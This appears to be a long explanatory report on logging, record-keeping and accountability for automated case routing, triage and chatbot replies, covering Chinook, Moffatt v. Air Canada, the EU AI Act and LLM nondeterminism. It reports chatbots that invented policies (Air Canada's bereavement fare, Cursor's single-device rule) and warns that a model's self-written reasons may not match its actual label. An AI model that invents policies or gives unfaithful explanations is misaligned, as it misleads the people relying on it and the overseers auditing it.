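The 83% figure does not show that these agencies were hiding something. The OAIC points out that an agency with the power to automate may not use it, and it counted only two agencies that outside sources suggested were automating without disclosure. It ran only simple searches that a member of the public might try, and did not ask the agencies directly. Still, someone who wanted to know whether a computer had decided their case could not have found out from most of these websites.

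Wording accounts for some of the silence. One regulator states on its website that it does not use AI in decisions without human oversight, and the OAIC found that the same regulator's online portal calculates fees automatically. Both can be true, because a fee calculator need not involve AI. Routing could escape notice in a similar way. The review concerned decisions, so an agency that regards labelling messages as administration could disclose every automated decision it makes without mentioning how it sorts correspondence.

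Under Australia's Freedom of Information Act, an unpublished rule must not put a person at a disadvantage that they could lawfully have avoided had they known about the rule. This helps only people who find out about the rule some other way. Mondaq reports that from 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's privacy law must disclose in their privacy policies when a program makes, or substantially shapes, decisions that significantly affect people. This might cover some routing and prioritisation, depending on how regulators interpret "substantially shapes".

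### Chinook and the deleted notes

Canada has the fullest account of what happens when someone challenges a decision in court after the records have been deleted. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), which decides visa applications, developed an Excel-based tool called Chinook in 2018 to handle a growing number of them. Chinook displays details from the department's main case system in columns and offers ready-made reasons for refusal that officers can adapt. Officers can also type working notes into it, which a user manual compares to post-it notes. At the end of each day, the department deletes everything Chinook generates.

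In Parliament, Kwan (2022), an opposition MP, asked whether the department kept these notes or deleted them. The department told the committee that its main system holds each officer's determination, the notes of the decision, the ground of refusal and the letter, and that it deletes none of these (committee evidence, openparliament.ca). The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns* reports a spokesperson's broader claim that all the information in Chinook was available in the system of record. The Federal Court later found one exception, the working notes. Lawyers told The Logic that they could not use deleted notes as evidence when challenging a refusal.

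The courts took a while to address the point. *Canada Study Permit Litigation* (Christian, 2022) describes the 2022 case *Ocran* as a test case in which the department sought judicial approval for Chinook and did not get it. The department filed an affidavit to address the absence of Chinook spreadsheets from the court record. According to *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools* (Prehar), the judge dismissed the student's case on other grounds and left that issue open.

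In *Haghshenas*, the Federal Court (2023) heard from an Iranian man who argued that an officer's decision in Ankara to refuse him a work permit was based on artificial intelligence. Justice Brown found that an officer had made the decision, though he accepted, in a passage quoted by BC Injury Law, that it had "input assembled by artificial intelligence". He held that this was irrelevant because a court asks whether the decision was reasonable and the process fair, and that to hold otherwise "would elevate process over substance". Prehar notes that nobody had briefed the court on how Chinook works and that the government had not answered the applicant's claims about it. Yet IRCC had already told a parliamentary committee, in its briefing *CIMM — Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022), that Chinook does not use AI, so the judge accepted a description of the tool that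 the department rejects.

Later applicants struggled to meet the burden of proof. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, read the cases as requiring a challenger to connect the tool to a specific error. In *Raja* (2023), the applicant had no evidence that Chinook had made the officer overlook anything, and Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* describes a later challenge that failed as speculation without "clear evidence". The deleted notes might have supplied that evidence or contained nothing of interest, and judges have been unable to tell which. In *Khosravi* (2023), an officer had failed to engage with a student's study plan, and Justice Grammond wrote that he did not know whether Chinook had caused the failure (quoted in Prehar).

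*Mehrara* (2024) dealt directly with the deletion. An officer using Chinook refused a study permit to Fatemah Mehrara, from Iran, who had a place on a management course in Canada. Her lawyers did not apply for an order to produce the Chinook material, because the material did not exist. They argued instead that the court record was incomplete without it. Justice Battista disagreed, reasoning that working notes record an officer's passing thoughts, that a court assesses the final reasons, and that judicial review would become unworkable if every note came before the court. Mehrara's file carried no risk indicator, which is a warning that officers may see when an application matches a pattern the department has found in past cases. The officer testified that she did not know what the risk indicators in Chinook were.

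Mehrara still won, because the officer's reasons did not address her detailed explanation of why a former workshop owner would want a management degree. The judge also warned that the daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", because another case might depend on the missing material, particularly one with a risk indicator.

For a refusal with written reasons, this is a defensible result. The applicant can compare the reasons with the evidence and show that they don't fit, without knowing how the software works. Someone with a misrouted letter can't do this, because nobody writes reasons for a label or a place in a queue. Prehar describes a separate IRCC tool that sorts applications into low, medium and high complexity and appears to approve eligibility automatically for the low group. The basis for the sorting is unknown. An applicant in the high group may get reasons for a refusal,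 but those reasons need not explain why the case went to the slower group.

Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes from *Mehrara* that judicial review is a poor way to learn how governments use such tools, and recommends access-to-information requests and new legislation instead. Requests may well produce manuals and policies, but they can't recover notes the department has deleted, so only legislation or a change of practice would help in an individual case.

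### When the customer keeps the record

The recipient of an automated reply has a copy of it. That copy decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death and asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket date. The airline's web page, which the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew and then claimed the reduced fare, but Air Canada refused the claim.

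Moffatt, the customer, had the burden of proof and met it with a screenshot. An Air Canada representative had admitted by email that the chatbot used "misleading words", so nobody disputed the content of its reply. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answers, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

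In *Moffatt*, the tribunal drew an adverse inference about the price of a bereavement fare, because Air Canada was best placed to prove the price and offered no evidence. It did not draw one about a missing chat log, and did not need to because it had the screenshot. The same reasoning could extend to a company that runs a chatbot and can't produce the conversation, but *Moffatt* does not establish that, and a small-claims tribunal does not bind other courts.

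Without the screenshot, Moffatt would have struggled to prove what the chatbot had said. The representative wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. Anyone who tested the chatbot after such an update would have got the right answer, and the customer's story would have looked like a misunderstanding. Even the screenshot shows only what happened in this case. The airline's records would be needed to show how many other grieving passengers had read the same text, and over what period.

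In April 2025, customers of Cursor, an AI coding program, worked out for themselves that a fault affected more than one person. Some found that the program kept logging them out when they moved between computers. One asked customer support and got an email, signed "Sam", saying that a subscription covered only one device. The customer posted the answer on Reddit, others discussed it there, and several announced that they were cancelling. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, then wrote that no such policy existed and that an AI support bot had given an incorrect answer. The company later said it would label AI-written support emails.

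In both cases there was a record because the customer kept a written copy. A caller who hears the wrong answer from a voice system usually has nothing to keep. The part-time worker who read in a chat window that he was not entitled to help with his rent, closed the window and gave up has no record either. People in that position are also the least likely to take screenshots, because they don't know the answer is wrong.

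### Human sorting often left no record either

A manager might object that nobody recorded these things when people did them. A clerk in a paper post room read each letter and put it in a tray, and nobody expected a note explaining the choice. The ruling in *Mehrara* rests on a similar idea, that the law requires officials to give their reasons but not their passing thoughts.

For the most part, agencies did not keep good records of how they sorted letters before they used software. An agency that logs every label its software gives, but keeps no record of how staff sort letters by hand, can't tell which method makes more mistakes.

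It is much weaker as an argument for keeping no log now. An investigator can ask a clerk how she usually reads a letter and watch her do it, but cannot do the same with a version of the software that the agency has since replaced. Clerks also differ, so if one tends to skip last lines, the next may not, and some of the letters will reach the right team. A classifier that gives too little weight to last lines does so with every letter until someone changes it. Knowing whether a fault recurs therefore matters more with software, even if software makes fewer mistakes overall.

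A clerk would have had to stop and write a note for each letter, but the software has already produced a label and a score, and keeping them takes little more than storage. Keeping the text of people's letters, however, creates privacy risks. The objection that records take too much work doesn't apply to Chinook, because officers there did write notes and the department deleted them.

### Three accounts of lost responsibility

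Good records do not guarantee that anyone will answer for an error. Philosophers and social scientists have described three ways responsibility gets lost, and a log helps much more with some than with others.

The problem of many hands, which Bovens applies to public accountability, goes back to a 1980 article by the political theorist Dennis Thompson on moral responsibility for government decisions. Thompson proposed looking at each official separately, asking whether their act or omission contributed to the result and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. He wanted to avoid blaming only the person at the top, or everyone equally. An audit trail suits this approach because it can show that one person approved the nine labels, another set the threshold, and a clerk opened the woman's letter on 4 March and closed it a minute later. A log therefore largely solves the problem, provided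 it includes the people who designed the system as well as those who used it.

The responsibility gap is harder to close. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that we hold people responsible for what they could foresee and control. When a machine keeps learning in use, its makers and operators can no longer predict what it will do, so it seems unfair to blame them, and nobody else is left to blame. If a chatbot invented a refund policy, a perfect log would prove that it had done so, but not that anyone could have foreseen it.

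Matthias's argument applies to fewer systems than it might appear to. A fixed rule does exactly what somebody wrote, and the DWP retrains its Whitemail model only for changes such as a new type of form. Someone also chose to let the software act without a check, and could foresee that it would make some mistakes, even if not which ones. A log does help here over time, because an organisation that has recorded ten invented policies can hardly claim that it could not foresee another. The gap may not matter much for compensation. The tribunal in *Moffatt* asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate, and did not need to find an employee who could have predicted what the chatbot would say.

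In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, described the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and those behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, after which much of the criticism fell on pilots who had suddenly had to take over from the autopilot.

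A log with too little detail can make it easier to blame a reviewer unfairly. A clerk who has to approve 400 drafted replies in a seven-hour day has about a minute for each. If the log contains only her name and the word "approved", the agency can blame her for a reply that wrongly told a part-time worker he had no claim. If it also records how many drafts she had that day, how long each was open and what information was on her screen, she can use it in her own defence. Even the more detailed log doesn't give her more time or the authority to hold a reply back.

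## When the law requires a log

Few laws require an organisation to log what its sorting software does with each case. The broadest is the EU's AI Act, under which providers must build logging into high-risk systems and deployers must keep the logs. The Act doesn't require logs from other systems, and many routing tools fall outside the high-risk category.

The Act covers only AI systems, meaning software that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A fixed rule that somebody wrote by hand generally falls outside this definition, however much harm it does. If the software does count as AI, its provider has to answer three questions in order:

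1. Does Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, include the use the provider intends?
2. If so, does the system meet one of the four conditions for an exemption in Article 6(3)?
3. Does the system profile individuals? If it does, it can't have an exemption.

A separate route, Article 6(1), covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The Article 6(3) exemptions don't apply there.

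The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, is the fullest official reading of these rules. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national regulators are likely to follow the Commission. The consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission intends to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026). No final version had appeared by early October, so the examples below may still change.

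### What the list of high-risk uses covers

Annex III names eight areas and lists specific uses within each. Three of these uses matter most for routing and prioritisation:

- evaluating emergency calls, dispatching or prioritising emergency services, and triaging emergency patients
- assessing whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, or granting, reducing, stopping or reclaiming them
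- allocating work on the basis of people's behaviour or personal traits

The entry on allocating work protects the worker, not the customer. Call-centre software that sends angry callers to the agents it rates as most patient is probably high-risk because of its effect on the agents. Software that sends each call to whoever has been free longest is not high-risk, although a misdirected caller may lose far more than the agent does.

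At the first step, the European Commission rejects the usual defence that staff make every decision, because human involvement does not change what a system is for. One of its examples is a tool that listens to emergency calls waiting in a queue and alerts the call-taker to any that sound life-threatening. The Commission classes this tool as high-risk even though the call-taker decides what to do.

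The provider defines the system's intended purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains that a deployer can become a provider without developing anything, by using a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose. A benefits office that used an ordinary office chatbot to assess and rank claims would take on the provider's duties, including logging.

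### How narrow the exemptions are

A system on the list can fall outside the high-risk category if it meets any one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing them, or performs a preparatory task. The reasoning is that such a system does not usually materially influence the decision. The provider judges for itself whether the system meets a condition, and there is no further test of how dangerous the system is. The European Commission wants the conditions read narrowly because they are an exception to rules that protect, among other things, fundamental rights.

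The Act's recitals give software that "classifies incoming documents into categories" as an example of a narrow procedural task, and most mail sorters fit that description. The Commission accepts as narrow any software that files visa papers into fixed folders such as "identity documents" and "travel itinerary", or sorts school applications by the grade applied for. It does not accept software that makes value judgements, such as labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" or giving them a score or a rank. To qualify, the visa software also must not hide documents from the official or suggest next steps.

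A preparatory task comes before the assessment and has very little effect on it. Indexing, searching and showing an official which legal provisions apply all qualify, but making a recommendation about the particular case does not.

For automated replies, the condition about completed work would cover a program that tidies up a letter an official has written, but it does not appear to cover one that drafts the letter for an official to check, because the official's work comes after the program's.

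The Commission is more lenient in some of its examples than in its general approach. It would exempt software that flags incomplete forms for return to the applicant, although a wrong flag could delay the application by weeks. It would also exempt software that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, on the grounds that the official must review the relevant information in the reports. An official with a large caseload may well read only the summary, which can omit information that matters to the decision.

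### Profiling and linked systems

A system profiles people if it automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their health, economic situation, reliability or behaviour. If a system on the list does this, the provider loses any exemption. Sorting people by age or sex alone does not necessarily count as profiling, because it need not involve a prediction or a judgement. The people profiled may also be staff. The European Commission describes a tool that evaluates recruiters' personal characteristics while checking their decisions for inconsistency, which is enough to rule out the exemption.

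However, profiling does not put a system on the Annex III list. A scanner that searches a company's post for signs of vulnerability may profile every sender and still need no log under the Act, because Annex III does not include that use.

Providers also can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into exempt parts. When several components together materially influence a decision in a high-risk use, the Commission treats them as one system, and a component that would be exempt on its own loses its exemption. It treats AI agents that work together through linked actions the same way. A procedural component can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed results into the examination of individual cases. A deployer therefore needs to know where each label goes next, which the provider of the sorter may not know.

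### Mail, ambulances and benefit claims

If the woman's benefits agency were in an EU country, its mail sorter would probably fall outside the list. The European Commission says that software is not covered if it only indicates which body or person should assess a benefit application, because it does not evaluate eligibility. The label "change of address" indicates which team should open the letter, not whether she qualifies. The Act would therefore not require a log of the label, even though it may have determined when she got her money.

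Her adviser could point to another of the Commission's examples, a tool that assesses and ranks benefit applications. It is high-risk partly because it influences the "timing or effective access" to benefits, and a wrong label from the sorter also affects timing. But the agency has the stronger argument, because the ranking tool evaluates applications and the sorter does not. If the agency feeds the sorter's labels into a program that ranks claims, the two would probably count as one high-risk system.

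An ambulance triage tool is much easier to classify. Software that ranks calls to 112, the EU's emergency number, by urgency is on the list. It evaluates each call, so its task is neither narrowly procedural nor preparatory, and it almost certainly profiles callers by assessing their health. A program that only transcribes a poor-quality call and picks out keywords for the call-taker is not on the list, and neither is one that schedules ordinary medical appointments. Some triage tools are also medical devices, which may make them high-risk under Article 6(1).

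Software that ranks benefit claims is on the high-risk list when it evaluates applications and sets their priority. The Commission's examples include a tool that allocates scarce home-care hours among people already eligible, so prioritisation can count even after eligibility is settled. A tool that flags sickness-benefit claims for fraud checks is also high-risk because a flag can lead to delay or suspension, even though a case handler then takes over.

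| | Mail sorter that picks a team | Ambulance triage tool | Ranking of benefit claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the Annex III list? | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow procedural or preparatory task? | No exemption needed | No, it evaluates calls | No, it evaluates and ranks claims |
| Profiles individuals? | Makes no difference | Almost certainly, by health | Almost certainly, by economic situation |
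| Does the Act require a log? | No, unless its labels feed a high-risk system | Yes | Yes |

### Urgent messages and chatbots

Some tools that can do serious harm are harder to classify. The DWP is outside the EU, but an agency in an EU country could build the same kind of flag for worrying messages from claimants. Such messages probably aren't emergency calls, because the European Commission draws on EU telecoms law to interpret the term, and under that law an emergency communication goes to an emergency call centre. The flag doesn't assess eligibility either, so the agency could argue that a tool built to find people at risk of harm needs no log.

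The weakness in the agency's argument is that an urgent flag is meant to prioritise. The Commission accepts that a tool for finding people who need preventive care is not on the list, but only if nobody uses its output to prioritise or otherwise influence access to the service. It is unclear whether a faster reply from a case manager counts as access to an essential service, and the final guidelines could usefully settle this.

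The man who was wrongly told that people in work can't get help with their rent might have the same difficulty. In the Commission's examples, a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claim is high-risk, while one that supplies facts such as the claimant's age is exempt. None of its public benefits examples covers a chatbot that tells claimants whether they qualify. If the provider intends the chatbot to check individual entitlement, it seems to be evaluating eligibility, but if the provider intends it for general enquiries, it is probably not on the high-risk list, even if it tells this man he has no claim.

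### What an exempt provider still has to document

A provider has no obligations under these rules if its system is not on the list. If the system is on the list but the provider claims an exemption, it must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market or into use. According to the European Commission, the assessment should describe the system's intended purpose, explain why the system is on the list, state which condition for exemption applies and why, and explain why the system does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in a public EU database.

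*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, kept both duties. Registration had been in doubt during the negotiations, and Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the political agreement reinstated it. But providers no longer have to include in the registration form a short summary of why they consider the system exempt or a list of the countries where it is available. An outsider can still see which condition a provider relies on, but the reasoning stays in the provider's files, where a regulator can ask for it.

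The regulator can fine a provider if it finds that the provider misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The database is therefore a sensible place to start for anyone challenging a tool. If a provider has registered its software as performing a "narrow procedural task", but the deployer's staff describe it as ranking claims, that would be good grounds for a complaint to the regulator.

None of this paperwork records what happened to a particular case. An exempt provider has to explain its classification once, but it does not have to log any letters.

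### What a high-risk system must log, and for how long

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the full text, which lists three purposes. The log must record events relevant for:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may have changed substantially since its assessment
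- helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use

All three concern the behaviour of the system. Letting a person find out what happened to their case is not among them, although a good log would often serve that purpose as well. (Other parts of the Act deal with human oversight and with explanations to individuals.)

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The 2026 amendment did not change either article.

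If the provider hosts the software and the contract gives the deployer no access to the logs, the deployer may have no logs "under its control" to keep. The duty then falls on the provider, with whom the claimant has no dealings. Deployers should settle in the contract who holds the logs and how quickly they can get them.

A dispute can easily last longer than six months. Suppose a tool ranks a benefit claim near the bottom on 4 March, the claimant complains in July and the agency answers at the end of August. If she then goes to an ombudsman, who asks for the log in October, an agency that keeps logs only for the minimum period will already have deleted it. A claimant could argue that a period "appropriate" to a benefits tool has to last as long as people have to complain and appeal. That seems the better reading, but the Act isn't explicit, and an agency that deletes its logs after six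 months will cite the minimum.

The Act also gives regulators more access than it gives claimants. Under the 2026 amendment, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can ask the AI regulator for documents kept under the Act. The regulator must get them from the provider or deployer where necessary. The woman would have to persuade one of these bodies to look into her case.

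### No list of fields for a triage tool

Article 12(3) sets minimum contents for a log, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd by comparing them with a database. The table compares that list with a possible equivalent for an ambulance triage tool.

| Required for remote biometric identification | A possible equivalent for ambulance triage |
|---|---|
| Start and end time of each use | When the call arrived and when the software graded it |
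| The database against which the system checked the input | The software version and the thresholds in force |
| The input data that led to a match | The caller's words as the software received them |
| The people who verified the result | The call-taker who accepted or changed the grade |

The Act does not expressly require anything in the right-hand column. The provider of a triage tool has to work out which events are "relevant" to the three purposes. One provider might log every call with its grade, while another might log only error messages and the daily number of calls at each grade.

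A regulator would have good grounds to reject the log of daily totals. A total would not reveal that the software had graded a heart attack as routine, and a provider probably couldn't identify risks from totals alone. Article 12 also requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, which for emergency calls suggests a record of each call. But this argument relies on what the article's general wording implies, and a provider may not hear it until after something has gone wrong.

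Even the biometric list would be an incomplete model, because it requires the input data only where the search led to a match. If a search fails to find someone it should have found, the input need not be recorded. A triage log built the same way would include the calls the software flagged as urgent but omit the urgent calls it missed.

Technical standards could fill the gap, and the natural place for a list of fields is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standards project on logging in AI systems. Under the Act, regulators presume that a system complies if it follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the European standards bodies have prepared at the Commission's request and the EU has published in its Official Journal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that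 only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had since come out, while the others were still in development. A provider can use ISO/IEC 24970 as a guide, but whatever stage the international text has reached, regulators do not yet presume that a system following it complies with the Act.

### When the duties start

The logging duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them, mainly because the standards and the national regulators weren't ready. The new dates depend on the type of system and on whether it was already in use.

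| System | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| New system on the Annex III list | 2 December 2027 |
| New system that is high-risk as part of a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing system intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
| Any other existing system | Only if its design changes significantly |

A system is "existing" if it was on the market or in use before the relevant date in the first two rows. This depends on when the first unit of that type and model reached the market. A private employer could therefore buy a work-allocation tool in 2029 and have no duty to keep logs, provided the first customer got the same design before December 2027. A public benefits agency that installs a ranking tool in November 2027 would have until August 2030 to comply.

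For a triage tool that is high-risk as a medical device, the Act's high-risk requirements apply from the later date of August 2028. Its logging duties may also be reduced, because the amendment allows the Commission to limit several of the Act's requirements, including Articles 12 and 19, where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

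Someone who challenges a decision before these dates can't rely on Article 12. They can still ask whether the organisation has started to build the logs it will need, and why it would wait if the software can already produce them.

### Canada and California

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making defines its scope by the type of decision instead of a list of uses. The Treasury Board directive applies to systems that federal departments use to make administrative decisions about people or to support the officials who make them. It covers hand-written rules as well as machine learning. Departments must document the decisions these systems make.

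Canadian departments also complete and publish a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Its questions include whether the audit trail shows which version of the system supported each decision and who the authorised decision-maker was. These questions come close to what an investigator needs, and the AI Act has no equivalent for a triage tool. But answering "no" worsens the assessment score without necessarily breaching the directive. The directive is also internal government policy, not a statute, and covers only federal bodies. A department might not apply it to a routing step that the department regards as administration that supports no decision.

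California has the clearest retention period. Since October 2025, its civil rights regulations have required employers to keep "automated-decision system data" for four years, eight times the AI Act's minimum. The term covers the system's inputs and outputs, and the data used to develop or customise it. A rejected applicant who suspects that software ranked older candidates lower could therefore ask for the rankings as well as her own file. The rule applies only to employment. It requires employers to preserve records, but it is less clear that they must create a record of a ranking that the software displayed and never saved.

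### What financial markets record

The most detailed rules on automated routing concern orders to buy and sell shares. When an investor places an order, a broker's software often chooses which exchange to send it to, and the choice can affect the price. MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, requires firms that trade at very high speed to keep accurate, time-ordered records of all their orders, including cancelled ones. Related rules require trading venues to keep the details of each order for five years, including codes for the person or algorithm responsible for deciding to trade and for carrying out the trade.

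The US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the creation of the Consolidated Audit Trail in 2012. Two years earlier, share prices had collapsed and recovered within minutes, and regulators had spent months piecing together what happened from the records of many firms. Brokers and exchanges now report when an order is received, routed, changed, executed or cancelled. Regulators can link these reports to follow one order across several firms.

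These systems undermine the objection that logging every routing step is impractical. Markets log billions of precisely timed events a day across competing organisations, while the DWP's two mail tools handle about 25,000 documents a day inside one department. The rules also show that a law can specify the fields to be logged, including the algorithm responsible, and that firms will then record them. The Consolidated Audit Trail is expensive to run, but much of the cost comes from its volume and from combining data across a whole industry, and a benefits agency would face neither problem.

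Privacy is a greater obstacle to logging letters than to logging securities orders. An order has a few dozen standard fields, but a letter may mention an illness, a violent partner or a child's name, so keeping a full copy in a log is itself a risk. Even in finance, the Securities and Exchange Commission decided in 2025 that brokers no longer have to report many customers' names and addresses to the Consolidated Audit Trail.

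It is also easier to judge from records whether an order was routed well than whether a letter was. A regulator who knows when an order reached an exchange can judge the routing from the data alone, by comparing the price the order got with the prices available elsewhere at that moment. A log can show that the woman's letter went to the records team at 9.14 on a Tuesday with the label "change of address", but somebody has to read the letter to find out that it should have gone to payments.

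## What to record for each case

Hardly any laws list the fields a routing log needs, so organisations have to work them out. A practical way is to start with the questions an investigator will ask: what happened, which version was running, who could have stopped it, whether similar cases were treated alike, and whether the fault recurs. An organisation can answer most of these questions by recording eight groups of fields.

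| Field | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Case ID and time of arrival | Which case is this, and when did the wait begin? |
| The text the software received, or a reference to it | What did the software have to go on? |
| Versions of the model, prompt, rules and thresholds | Which version and rules applied that day? |
| Label and score, runner-up label and score | How close was the case to different treatment, and which other cases were as close? |
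| Queue entered, and its length at that moment | Why did the case wait as long as it did? |
| Times of first human view and of the outcome | When could someone first have stopped the error? |
| Reviewer, any override, and the reason for it | Who could have stopped it, and how often do staff disagree with the software? |
| Text drafted and text sent | What did the person read, and who or what wrote it? |

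The case ID has to stay the same from the post room to the outcome. If the scanner, the classifier and the casework system each assign their own number, nobody can join the records later. The arrival time should be when the letter reached the organisation. If the post room takes four days to scan the letter and the log starts with the scan, the recorded wait will be four days too short.

A reference to the input, such as a document number, saves space and avoids another copy of someone's letter. It works only if it leads to exactly what the software received. A link to the scanned image is not enough if another program turned the image into text first.

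Each record can include a version number for the settings instead of a copy of every setting, as long as that number leads to a dated history of the thresholds, the rules and the prompt (the instruction that a language model gets along with the letter). The history should also name whoever approved each change.

Organisations probably leave out the runner-up, the label with the second-highest score, more often than any other field. Suppose a letter about a missing payment gets the label "change of address" with a score of 0.47, and "missing payment" scores 0.45. The scores are nearly equal, so a rule that sends close calls to a person would have caught the mistake. If the scores are 0.95 and 0.02, the classifier has made the mistake with high confidence, and the organisation needs better training data or a different set of labels.

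"First human view" should mean that a person opened the letter, not that it appeared in a list on someone's screen. The record should include reviewers' confirmations as well as their overrides. A short menu with a comment box works better for recording the reasons for overrides than comments alone, because menu choices can be counted.

### Ranks, replies and cases without a flag

Unlike a routing label, which depends on one letter, a case's place in a queue depends on all the other cases in it. A score of 0.6 can put a case third on a quiet Monday and three-hundredth on a busy Friday. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from one run to the next, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) accordingly count the support queue as part of a customer-service system's state, along with the clock and the order database.

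If each record holds the time the case entered the queue, its score, any later change to the score and the time someone took it, an investigator can rebuild the queue as it stood at any moment. The rebuilt queue consists of the cases that had entered by then and that nobody had yet taken, so the log doesn't have to copy the whole queue every time a case arrives. The investigator can also count the cases that arrived later and were opened sooner. If the rebuilt queue is shorter than the stored queue length, records are missing. Recording how many staff were working on the queue also helps, since a case can wait three weeks in a short queue if the team is on leave.

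To find out why an automated reply was wrong, an investigator needs the draft, the text sent, the name of anyone who changed the draft, and any guidance passages the system retrieved, as they stood that day. Many reply systems search the organisation's guidance for relevant passages and add them to the language model's input. In the case of the man who asked about help with his rent and was told that people in work have no claim, the search may have found an outdated page, the model may have misreported the right page, or a member of staff may have shortened a correct draft and cut the exception that applied to him. The organisation would have to fix its guidance in the first case, its software in the second and its staff training in the third.

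Cases that the software did not flag need the same record as those it did, including the score. An organisation that logs only the alerts, because there are far fewer of them, cannot estimate recall, compare how long flagged and unflagged cases waited, or find the cases that fell just short of the threshold.

### Why a language model's output has to be stored

A fixed rule or an ordinary classifier normally gives the same result when rerun on the same text with the same settings, so an organisation that lost the label could work it out again. This may not be possible with a language model.

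The model calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program called a decoder then picks one, often by a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. In a toy example with four possible tokens, Hydari and Iqbal calculate that the most likely one has an 87% chance at a temperature of 0.5, 64% at 1 and 45% at 2. The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a single different draw can change everything after it. If the first word of a label changes, the letter may go to a different team.

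A model's output can vary between set-ups even at a temperature of zero, when the decoder always takes the most likely token. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave maths and coding problems to four small models on twelve set-ups, which differed in the type of chip, the number of chips and the number of requests processed together. With a common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups. That model writes out long chains of reasoning, in which small differences can grow. For the two models that answer more directly, the standard deviation was below 2 points on each of the main tests.

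The variation comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits of every result. Adding 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because each small number is rounded away when it is added. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, which brings the total to 1.01. Such differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied. In one pair of runs that Yuan and colleagues compared, one run gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from that word. Switching to 32-bit numbers removed nearly all the variation.

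The order of the additions can change because a server handles several customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects how it divides the work. Willison (2025) quotes a post in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab called this varying load the main reason nearly all such services give varying outputs. A letter that is nearly tied between two labels could therefore go to payments or to records depending on how busy the provider's server was. This should happen far less often than the maths results might suggest, because a label is much shorter than a maths solution, but nobody can tell from the letter whether it has happened.

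Providers can also replace a model with a newer version without changing its name (*Stochastic CHAOS*, 2026), so the version field should hold both the most specific identifier the provider offers and the date.

Engineers can make a model's outputs repeat exactly. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab wrote calculation routines whose results don't depend on batch size and got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of an open model. The basic version reduced the server's throughput by about 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for organisations that run a model on their own servers. An agency that buys access to a model online usually can't control how the provider runs it. Even an agency with its own servers would find it cheaper to store a reply, which takes up a few kilobytes,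 than to guarantee that it can generate the same reply again in two years.

Reruns are still useful for finding faults. Hydari and Iqbal recommend repeating a problem case with the random draws and the inputs held fixed, to see whether the prompt, the retrieved material or the model version caused the problem. This works only if the log includes all of these.

### What a stated reason is worth

A language model can also write a reason for its label, such as "The sender gives a new address." Storing this under "reason for decision" could give a complainant who asks why her letter went astray a satisfying but false answer. Rystrøm and colleagues' warning about such explanations applies here. The model generates the reason token by token, just as it generated the label, and nothing in that process requires the reason to match the label.

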